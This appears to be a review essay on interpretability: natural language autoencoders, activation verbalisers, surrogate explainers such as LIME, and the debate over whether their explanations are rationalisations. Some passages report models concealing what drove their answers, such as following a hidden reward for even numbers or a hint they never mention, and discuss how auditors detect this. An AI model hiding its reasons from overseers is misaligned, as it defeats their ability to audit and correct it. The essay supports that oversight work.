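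More training does not necessarily make descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. During the first 100 rounds, the descriptions became more informative on every test. After that, they became less useful for finding out how the target model had solved a maths problem or which period it had placed a book in, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may lose details useful to an auditor as they gain details that improve reconstruction.

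Researchers also tried rewarding true claims directly. A second language model compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, then raised or lowered the reward accordingly. Using this reward throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vague. For example, one text announced a Korean language event and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary verbaliser wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the new reward called the text an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

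Using the extra reward only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate with much less vagueness. But the second model had instructions to ignore any claim it could not check, including claims about the target's inner state. The reward therefore improved claims that an auditor could already check against the transcript, but did not directly improve those that only the verbaliser can supply.

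### The cost of reading activations

A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about five million tokens, even at a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a much longer text, so auditors have to choose which passages to examine.

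Describing the average of neighbouring activations, rather than each activation, saves money. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging works for information spread over a whole passage. For instance, when a model had invented a record, averaging over the invented part made the descriptions more likely to reveal that it was invented. But in models with a secret word, the word was easiest to find at the start of the reply, and averaging diluted it.

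Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Developers may not have to repeat the training for every new version, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in the fraction of variance explained. People outside the laboratories can try the method on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B through Neuronpedia, a public website described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

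### Answers through a short list of concepts

Neither an oracle nor a natural language autoencoder shows which part of an activation led to a particular statement. The predictive concept decoder, which Huang and colleagues built for the study that included the prime-number experiment, makes this easier to trace. It has two parts:

- The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each of them a direction in the space of possible activations. For each token, it measures how strongly the activation expresses every concept, keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero.
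- The decoder is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. It receives the remaining concepts and a question, but never the activation itself.

The encoder does not receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to suit a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on ordinary web text. The target model read 32 tokens, the encoder received the activations for the last 16 of them, and the decoder had to predict the 16 tokens that followed. This stage needed no labelled answers. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder on questions about what the target model had assumed about its user, such as whether the user was married. A separate program labelled each concept based on the texts in which it was strongest.

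An auditor can compare the decoder's answers with these labels. When Huang and colleagues gave the Llama model 50 harmful requests, it refused and usually cited the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the strongest concepts included one whose label referred to legal or formal contexts. That gives the answers about liability some support, but the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could have been active for other reasons.

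The short list can also leave out important information. In one test, Huang and colleagues used a trick that gets the target model to provide dangerous instructions. The decoder identified what the model was about to do more than three times as often when it received the full activations instead of the 16 concepts. The version with full activations was also the best at revealing that the model had used the secret hint in the prime-number experiment.

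## Is an account from a different mechanism an explanation or a rationalisation?

A linear formula fitted around one loan application works differently from the bank's model, and a verbaliser does not repeat the calculation that produced the activation it describes. Critics conclude that such explainers only rationalise, giving plausible reasons that did not produce the decision. Defenders reply that scientists learn a great deal from models that work very differently from the things being studied.

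*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives an example of why a rationalisation can be a problem even when the reason sounds good. A manager turns down a plan to improve a company's computer systems and blames a lack of money, but is really worried about how the changes would affect their own role. A lack of money would be a good reason to refuse, but if the staff find the money, the manager will still refuse, because the decision never depended on it.

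### The objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that explanations of black box models "must be wrong". One of Rudin's objections is that a surrogate that matches the target model's output on 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a person who receives a single explanation cannot tell which group it belongs to. Rudin concludes that the person can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

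Rudin's other complaint would apply even if the surrogate and the model agreed almost perfectly. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in the American data, so a surrogate that uses race could match the model's predictions fairly well. A defendant who was told "the model predicts that you will be arrested because you are black" would still have a false belief about the model.

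Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the commercial system that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model cannot fit a curved relationship with age, for instance, so its race term may have picked up part of the effect of age that the model missed.

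Babic, Gerke and colleagues raised a similar objection in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They point out that the reasons an explainer gives need not be the actual reasons for a prediction, or even be causally connected to it. Doctors may then have "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. Babic and colleagues also worry that someone investigating a misdiagnosis would have only an approximate account of the function that made the mistake, or several such accounts if the medical device contains several opaque components. Babic and Cohen (2023) later called explainability algorithms "insincere-by-design".

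Some explainers have a closer causal connection to the model than others. In records of real defendants, race and criminal history are correlated, so a surrogate fitted to those records may use one in place of the other. LIME tests the target model on altered inputs, so it cannot name race as a reason if the model has no input for race. Its coefficients therefore have a causal connection with the model's behaviour, although they do not describe the steps between input and output.

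### Could an explainer match perfectly?

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong rests on a dilemma. If an explainer differs from the target model on some inputs, some of its explanations are false. If it matches the model completely, the model is unnecessary, because the explainer could do the same job and people could understand it. Babic and colleagues make much the same argument.

The bank example illustrates the second possibility. The two-step decision tree matches every decision of the bank's model, so the bank could replace the model with the tree.

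But the dilemma applies only to explainers that could replace the model. The counterfactual for our applicant was that she would have got the loan with a high income and low debt. This is exactly true of the bank's model, but it is incomplete, because the bank could not use it to assess other applications.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that supporters of counterfactuals often say these explanations cannot be false because they come from the target model itself. Sullivan replies that a program still has to choose which of many true counterfactuals to report. An explanation can therefore mislead people without containing a false statement.

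### The objection as an argument

The philosopher Will Fleisher has restated the rationalisation objection as an argument with three premises:

1. An explainer computes a different function from the target model.
2. An explainer matches the target model's outputs imperfectly.
3. If both of these things are true of an explainer, it probably does not give a significant degree of understanding of the target model.

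It follows that explainers do not give a significant degree of understanding. This conclusion is weaker than that of Babic and colleagues, since the understanding may be real but too limited to be useful. Fleisher chose the weaker version because it is easier to defend, so a successful reply to it would count for more.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME's formula is readable because it computes something much simpler than a neural network does, and no formula that simple could match a large network on every input. Fleisher rejects the third premise because people learn from many scientific models that also work differently from what they represent and make imperfect predictions.

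### How false models help scientists

The ideal gas law is a standard example:

$$PV=nRT$$

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P* and volume *V* of a gas to the amount of gas *n* and its temperature *T*, with *R* as a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another, which is not true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation allows for these effects and is more accurate. But a student who learns the simpler law still understands something about gases, such as why a balloon swells as it rises into thinner air.

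Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. Fleisher describes three ways idealisations help people understand things, and argues that LIME helps in all three.

The first is simplification. A person could calculate the output of LIME's formula with pen and paper, but could not do the same for a large network. Fleisher admits that this proves little on its own, because anyone can write down a simple model that is false.

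Idealisations can also show what does not matter. The ideal gas law treats the effect of molecules on one another as zero, which shows physicists that the effect is negligible at low pressure and high temperature. When LIME explains why a network labelled a photograph as a cat, it may grey out everything except the face. The greyed-out parts may have had a small influence on the network, but LIME treats that influence as zero to show that they made no important difference.

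Finally, an idealisation can focus attention on one pattern by leaving out things that matter. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that has not. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists have used a model in which two bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model assumes asexual reproduction and an infinite population, which removes the effects of chance. Chance and sexual reproduction affect real bats, but including them would obscure the long-term benefit of returning favours. Fleisher compares this with LIME, which ignores drastic changes to a loan application. Such changes might well affect the decision, but an applicant is more likely to be able to make small ones.

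These features are only evidence that a distortion is a useful idealisation. Fleisher says that the explainer must also meet ordinary scientific standards, such as fitting the observations and making good predictions. A sceptic may ask how anyone can know that an explainer is right about a target model that nobody understands. Fleisher answers that scientists are in the same position with the climate or subatomic particles, which they understand only through models.

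People who study AI models have one advantage over many scientists. A bank's analysts can run its model on any application they like, while biologists cannot rerun the evolution of bats. This should make it easier to find where a surrogate fails than where many scientific models fail.

### Knowing where a model fails

Mittelstadt and colleagues had already compared explainers with scientific models in 2019, but drew a more cautious conclusion. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for much everyday engineering, but satellite navigation needs corrections from general relativity. Newtonian physics remains useful because engineers know when they need the corrections.

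Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided a model's properties into those known to match the thing it represents, those known not to match, and those not known to do either. They argue that people can rely on an approximation only if they know where it is accurate, where it is inaccurate and where its behaviour is uncertain. An expert with this knowledge can use an approximation to answer many what-if questions, but a lay person without it may be misled. In 2019, they found that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or fully working out where the approximations were accurate.

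Páez also argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that a very simple scientific model and a more detailed one usually represent the same thing, such as a gas. In AI, a surrogate represents another model, which developers have usually trained to find useful correlations rather than causes.

Páez judges a surrogate by whether it helps people use the target model and draw correct conclusions about it, not by whether the two resemble each other. On this view, a decision tree could give a bank clerk some understanding of the model but give none to an applicant who cannot follow it. Páez thinks short lists of rules and small trees generally do better than explanations of single decisions, which are often fragile and hard for non-experts to interpret.

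### When a distortion is harmless

Sullivan gives an example of an idealisation that went wrong. The Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computing power, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres. Nitrogen from farms travelled much further in the model, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped. The ideal gas law also contains falsehoods, but they hardly affect the answer in the conditions where physicists use it, whereas the Dutch simplification affected what people wanted to know.

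The same test applies to the surrogates in the bank example. The first one started at about −3.3 points and added 50 for a high income and 30 for low debt. Our applicant has a low income and high debt. Changing her income alone would really add 40 points, and changing her debt alone would add 20. The surrogate overstates both gains by 10 points, but it correctly shows that income would make more difference than debt, so the error is harmless if that is all she wants to know.

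If the pass mark is 70, it is also harmless when she asks whether a high income alone would get her the loan. The surrogate predicts a score of 46.7 and the model would give her 40, so she would be right to expect a refusal. But if the pass mark were 45, the surrogate would lead her to expect approval. She might spend a year finding a better-paid job, and the bank would still refuse her.

A more local surrogate, which starts at about 0 and adds about 40 points for high income and 20 for low debt, would avoid this mistake. But it predicts only 60 points for someone with both, when the model gives 90. If the pass mark is 70, the applicant would wrongly conclude that she could not get the loan even if she changed both her income and her debt.

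| Points for income and debt | Pass mark of 70 | Pass mark of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 30 | All four decisions right | Wrong about high income with high debt |
| 40 and 20 | Wrong about high income with low debt | All four decisions right |

Both surrogates leave out the 30 extra points for having a high income and low debt together. Whether that omission matters depends on the pass mark, which appears in neither formula. Fleisher's reply refutes the general claim that a different and imperfect mechanism cannot give much understanding, but it does not show that any particular explanation is safe to rely on. The user also needs to know which questions the explanation can be used to answer.

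### Sullivan's criteria

Sullivan proposes a way to tell useful idealisations from deceptive explanations. An explainer has to meet the standard at each of four stages, and the stages have to fit together:

- Purpose. What is the explanation for in this setting, and what should it be for?
- Practice. What kind of idealisation does the explainer use, and why does it suit the purpose?
- Ideals and rules. What values guide this kind of idealisation, and what test shows that the explainer lives up to them?
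- Presentation. Do the people who receive the explanation know what it is for and where its limits are?

For the second stage, Sullivan tries out an account by the philosopher Michael Strevens, known as minimalist idealisation. A good model, on this account, picks out the factors that made a difference and distorts only those that did not. Sullivan then considers three rules for testing whether an explainer does this:

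- Map. The explainer *e* gives the same output as the target model *b* for every input, so $e(x)=b(x)$ for all *x*.
- Elimination. Removing any of the features that the explainer treats as irrelevant leaves the target model's decision unchanged. If *X* is the set of all features and *Y* is any group of supposedly irrelevant ones, then $b(X\setminus Y)=b(X)$.
- Probability. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

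An explainer can pass the map rule without naming the features that the target model uses, as in Rudin's example about race. The elimination rule checks the features directly, but explanations that make poor advice can still pass it. Suppose LIME has room for only one feature and names our applicant's low income as the reason for her refusal. We can test this by removing her debt, which here means changing it from high to low. Her score rises to 20, still below the pass mark of 70, so the explanation passes. An explanation that named only her high debt would pass too, because a high income would raise her score to just 40. Either problem was enough for a refusal, so both explanations are reasonable answers to why the model refused her, but neither shows her that she has to fix both problems.

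This is why the purpose has to come first. Sullivan makes a similar point about counterfactuals meant to help people get a different decision. If an applicant's race weighed most in a decision, advice about what she can change has to leave out the main reason for it. Sullivan accepts this omission if the applicant knows she is getting advice and not an explanation of the decision.

Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods often fail as minimalist idealisations. LIME and SHAP do not satisfy the map rule, and in one comparison even the best method agreed with the target model only about 85 per cent of the time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule, so the argument there relies on less direct evidence that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP into hiding the most important feature.

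One remedy is to use several explainers together, as chemists use two models of chemical bonds that rest on incompatible assumptions. Sullivan thinks this may suit auditors better than ordinary users, who can find several explanations confusing. Someone would also have to decide how to weigh explanations that conflict.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a more modest aim based on constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory should fit everything anyone has observed but need not reveal the hidden workings behind it. A surrogate must therefore reproduce every available output of the target model, which is a stricter requirement than usual. This approach avoids the charge of rationalisation, but only because nobody claims that the surrogate shows the model's true reasons for a decision.

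### Errors that nobody intended

The debate began with surrogates, but critics have extended the objection to language models. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations come from a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". Someone who challenges a LIME explanation of a decision is therefore challenging an approximation, and cannot challenge the reasoning that led to the decision.

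Verbalisers work from the target model's activations, which also affect what the model does next. If an activation changes, the description may change too.

However, the idealisation reply does not defend their confabulations, which are ordinary errors. In the rabbit couplet, the verbaliser quoted a sentence about a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such sentence. Nobody introduced that falsehood to simplify the description or to draw attention to something important. A physicist using the ideal gas law knows that it leaves out the forces between molecules, but a reader of the description has no warning that the quotation is made up.

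### From the model to the world

An explanation can also be right about the target model and still mislead someone about the world. Oh and Jin discuss neural networks that other researchers had trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. This explanation was faithful, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers had nothing to do with the disease and predicted it only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance when researchers tested them on images from new hospitals.

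Testing in new hospitals might not reveal every such problem. Suppose sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones in every hospital researchers can reach. A network that relies on position and one that relies on signs of disease in the lungs would then make identical predictions, however many images the researchers collected. An X-ray of a sick patient lying the way healthy patients do would show which feature a network used. But researchers would have to create or look for such a case, which takes knowledge of the disease and of how hospitals take X-rays.

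Oh and Jin therefore distinguish two claims that a scientist might base on a faithful explanation of a reliable model. The strong claim is that the explanation shows how the predicted phenomenon, such as a disease, works. They argue that this would not follow even if the model were right about every possible case, because two models can give the same answers through different internal structures. The weak claim is that the explanation suggests a hypothesis worth testing. They accept this only if there is also outside support, such as an established theory or a way to test the hypothesis.

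This limits the comparison with the ideal gas law. That law helps people understand gases because physicists have tested it against real ones. An analyst normally tests a LIME formula only against the target model, so at best it helps people understand the model. But Oh and Jin's argument doesn't support the charge of rationalisation either, because the heat maps correctly showed what the networks relied on.

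### What each side has conceded

The critics accept some uses of explainers. Rudin accepts that many of them usefully summarise how a model's predictions vary with its inputs, but would prefer to call the results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Babic and colleagues think that researchers could use several approximations of a model to form hypotheses to test. They object mainly to regulators making explanations a condition for selling AI-based medical devices.

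Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the model does. LIME and counterfactual search automate much the same process but then select or summarise the results. Leonelli agrees with Rudin's criticism of explainers but concedes that Rudin's solution, a simpler model, is no longer available in many areas, because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model.

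The defenders have also conceded a good deal. Fleisher accepts that successful uses of explainers may be rare now, and claims only that there is no reason in principle why they must fail. In a later talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), Fleisher called disagreement between explanation methods one of their biggest problems.

Hatherley and colleagues say that explainers are no "silver bullet" for opaque medical AI, but they defend a limited benefit they call functional understanding. A doctor who can predict how a change in a patient's data would affect the model's output understands something about the model, even without knowing how it works inside. They accept that explanations can be biased or make people rely too much on a model, but reply that explanations from human experts have the same faults. That is a fair answer to critics who demand perfect explainers,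 but a wrong explanation is no more useful to the person who receives it just because human experts also give wrong ones.

The two sides still disagree about what people need to know before they rely on an explanation. Babic and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee in advance that an explainer will give users an understandable explanation for every input. Fleisher would judge explainers by how well they are supported, as scientists judge other models. A single what-if claim is often easy to settle. Before the bank tells our applicant that a higher income would get her the loan, it can raise the income on her application and run its own model again.

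## Does close agreement with the model show that an explanation is true?

Suppose another bank's model refuses everyone who lives in one postcode and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 live in that postcode, and 480 of them have low incomes. Only 20 of the other 500 have low incomes. An analyst who does not know the model's rule fits a surrogate to its decisions, and the resulting surrogate refuses applicants with low incomes and approves the rest.

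| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| In the postcode | 480, all refused | 20, all refused |
| Elsewhere | 20, all approved | 480, all approved |

The surrogate agrees with the model about 960 applicants, so its fidelity is 96 per cent. Yet income did not cause a single refusal.

The analyst can test this by taking a refused applicant with a low income, changing only her postcode and running the model again. The model now approves her, while the surrogate still predicts a refusal. If the analyst raises her income instead, the model still refuses her.

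The surrogate agrees with the model so often because income and postcode nearly always go together among these applicants. If the analyst made up 1,000 applications in which all four combinations were equally common, agreement would fall to 50 per cent, no better than chance. Reporting only the 96 per cent agreement also leaves out the most informative real applications, the 40 where the surrogate was wrong. The model refused all 20 applicants with high incomes in the postcode and approved all 20 with low incomes elsewhere, which is evidence against the surrogate's explanation.

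### Explanations that hardly depend on the model

An explanation can also look convincing when it has little to do with the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that explain an image classifier by highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly affected its output. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so accurate highlights should have changed completely.

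Some maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights in the model's upper layers, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, stayed almost the same. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which a simple program can find without a trained network. These "sanity checks" can rule a method out, but passing them is only weak evidence in its favour, because a map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong things.

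A 2026 experiment raised a similar worry about natural language autoencoders. Their training normally starts from Claude's guesses about what a text would make the target model represent. The researchers trained one autoencoder this way on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For another, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text, such as that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

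Both autoencoders then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded good reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.8 split their descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim against the text, allowing partial credit.

| Claude's starting descriptions | Variance explained before and after reinforcement learning | True claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 61%, then 70% | 21%, then 7.6% |
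| Deliberately false | 33%, then 68% | 0.08%, then 0.7% |

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites this result as evidence that training for reconstruction does not by itself select explanations a reader can take at face value. The false start hardly affected the second autoencoder's final reconstruction, but that autoencoder kept making false claims. The ordinary autoencoder became less truthful even as its reconstruction improved.

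One likely reason is that the descriptions end by quoting the last word of the text, and Claude usually quoted it correctly even when it had to invent everything else. An autoencoder that started from the descriptions' final paragraphs alone still explained 67 per cent of the variance. The false claims may also carry information, because a false story about Portuguese weaving still points to textiles.

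Reinforcement learning did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. When Claude added a love of ancient Carthage to every starting description, fewer than 1 per cent of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 200 rounds of training. Irrelevant statements take up space that the verbaliser could use for something else, but a false but related statement may still help reconstruction.

These results come from one small and fairly old model, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's published recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 whose claims were true far more often. The text supported 64 per cent of its claims about themes, 28 per cent about entities such as people and places, and 24 per cent about details. One description of a passage on Korean historical records, for example, mentioned royal annals that were not in the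 passage. The two studies used different judges, so their rates are not strictly comparable. Still, the Opus autoencoder explained only 61 per cent of the variance, less than either of the Qwen ones, so a higher reconstruction score does not mean that an autoencoder is more truthful.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain the gap by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing its role. They imagine a description that makes two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation. The second could be false, and the model might actually be estimating the reader's social class. Training would penalise the mistake only if it led the reconstructor to a worse activation.

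Denamganaï proves a more general point. Imagine that a program swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever the verbaliser writes them, and another program swaps them back before the reconstructor sees the text. The reconstructor still produces the same activations, but a person who reads the text in between gets the opposite message. In symbols, with AV for the verbaliser, AR for the reconstructor and *σ* for any reversible change of wording:

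$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV})=\mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}$$

The two changes cancel out, so every reconstruction score stays the same. Even a perfect score therefore cannot guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. The proof does not show that training produces such a mismatch, and an autoencoder that starts from ordinary English may well keep the ordinary meanings.

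Experiments on single claims suggest that reconstruction depends mostly on the general topic. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. Reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Still, reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which is also consistent with reliance on the general topic.

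Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of changing them. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the reconstructor can partly distinguish them. However, deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, and that deleting true claims does more harm because they are usually the closest. The differences were too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

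Using the score to detect false claims would be even riskier if someone wanted to deceive the auditor. Dingeto found that deliberate editing could remove about 87 per cent of the penalty that such claims would otherwise cause.

### Reading or guessing?

A description may be true without coming from the activation. A verbaliser is itself a language model that has learned from ordinary text what usually goes together, so it can guess details instead of reading them from the activation, and a guess may happen to be right. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, give the example of a sentence about the Directors Guild of America Awards on 9 March 2002, hosted by Carl Reiner. A verbaliser might recognise an awards ceremony but fill in the wrong date or host. The paper lists the verbaliser's own expectations as one possible source of such invented details, along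 with too little training and a poor match between the activation and the model that reads it.

One way to check whether a verbaliser reads a model's internal states is to withhold the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gives the verbaliser only the text that the target model received and asks the same questions. On some tasks from earlier studies, the activations seemed to add nothing, so success on those tasks shows little about whether a verbaliser can read those states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise say that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests with known answers. They use the tests to compare autoencoders, particularly at different stages of training.

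Better tests use answers that are not in the text. The secret-word models described earlier allow such a test. Bazzani and Mossing also tested things that a model might infer from a text but be unable to report: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of a person writing in English. They removed texts that stated the answer and asked Qwen3-8B about the rest using 32 different wordings. With almost all of them, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

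This is good evidence that the descriptions conveyed information the target model had but could not state. It is less clear how much the descriptions would help an auditor with a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions from the text alone much more accurately than Qwen did, which left less for the descriptions to add.

Šekrst and Geld point out another drawback of tests with known answers. Researchers know the secret word in these tests because they put it there, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal in an ordinary model has no known answer to compare with. People most want these tools for cases like the auditor's.

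Zhao and colleagues tried to make the reading easier to inspect. One model rewrites the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions using only the rewritten text. If an answer is wrong, an auditor can check whether the mistake was already in the rewritten text.

Training rewarded rewrites that preserved the gist, details, names and numbers. The method scored up to 17.1 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method on recovering the gist, and up to 9.3 points higher on details. It also invented patients' names far less often when the source was a clinical summary. However, the same language model supplied the rewards for gist and detail and scored the main results, which may favour the method. Many of the rewrites were also highly repetitive. As with text inversion, even a perfect rewrite would not show what the target model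 did with the text.

### Comparison with the transcript

Denamganaï measured how much the autoencoder's description helps someone tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. The test used about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user had asked for, then altered one or two claims to make up to eight false versions. Another language model, acting as judge, had to pick the true account using either the description or the transcript.

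The score is the share of false accounts that the judge ranks below the true one. A judge can do slightly better than chance from the wording of the accounts alone, so Denamganaï also gave it evidence from the wrong conversation and calculated:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the judge's score with the wrong evidence. For Qwen, the judge scored 0.563 with the wrong description and 0.615 with the right one, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12 per cent. For Gemma, the gain was about 25 per cent. With the transcript, the gain was between 92 and 100 per cent.

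The descriptions were much more useful when the false accounts came from other conversations, with the judge scoring 0.857 for Qwen against a baseline of about 0.5. This matches the distinction Šekrst and Geld draw, since the descriptions could show which conversation an activation came from but gave little help in telling what was true of it.

A transcript is bound to be a better source than activations for questions about its own contents. An auditor hopes to get information from activations that the transcript lacks, especially about why the model behaved as it did.

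### Changing something and watching the model

An analyst can find out whether the postcode on an application mattered by changing it and seeing what the model does. Researchers can test a description of an activation in a similar way, by changing the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the rabbit couplet. They edited the verbaliser's description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the target model's own activation:

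$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z)$$

Here *h* is the model's activation at the line break, *z* is the description, and *α* sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and one version ended with "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan for the rhyme may lie partly in other layers or at other words, or that the reconstruction may have been inaccurate.

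The result is good evidence that the activation affected the rhyme, but it does not support everything in the description, which also contained an invented quotation. Since the edited text was full of the word "mouse", the change might simply have made that word more likely anywhere.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of one activation, replacing the idea of a reward for even numbers with that of a penalty. Although they edited nothing else, the resulting change made odd answers more common than a random change did.

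Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice but think the evidence doesn't justify the word "belief". The activation might represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and either would respond to the edit in the same way. The experiment supports the claim that information about the reward affected the answer, which may be all that an auditor needs.

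Editing activations requires access to the model's internals. A simpler test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do when its input changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and used a language model to investigate its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a random-number function and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers.

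The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into labelled features. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone. Two other predictor models gave the same overall result.

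The tools improved some predictions and worsened others. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Someone who reads that a model is representing "max" and a range of numbers still has to guess whether one led to the other.

The causes in that study were varied, so the information may not have been in the activations. Denamganaï's second experiment helps separate the possibilities. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one option. Sometimes a model changed its answer to follow the hint, and sometimes the hint pointed to the answer it would have given anyway. The transcripts looked alike, but Denamganaï could tell the cases apart by running the models without the hint.

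A simple probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, so the information was available. But the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and no judge that used them gained more than 8 per cent.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test and found that performance improved only early in training. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe results show that this cannot fully explain the results for every model and every hint.

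### Codes, repetition and confidence

Because a single claim is often hard to test, researchers have looked for signs that a description is unreliable. One sign would be a private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. If the reconstructor had relied on hidden patterns in the wording, its performance should have dropped sharply. It dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

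Dingeto did find private codes, though in much smaller systems trained on artificial stories and market scenes. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor relied on false statements. A separately trained reconstructor relied on them far less but still used the true ones, so the false ones were a convention between the original pair. Denamganaï had Qwen's and Gemma's reconstructors read each other's descriptions, and found no sign of such a convention for Qwen and some sign of one for Gemma. The descriptions of both models were poor at separating true accounts from false ones, so private codes are unlikely to be the main reason for that weakness.

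A paraphrase test can't detect ordinary falsehoods. If a description places an event at the wrong university, its French translation will too, and the reconstructor may perform just as well with the translation.

Repetition across tokens is more useful as a rough guide to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which appeared at several of those tokens were more likely to be true. Invented details often change from one token to the next. But a verbaliser with a lasting bias can make the same mistake at every token, so repetition should raise an auditor's confidence only somewhat.

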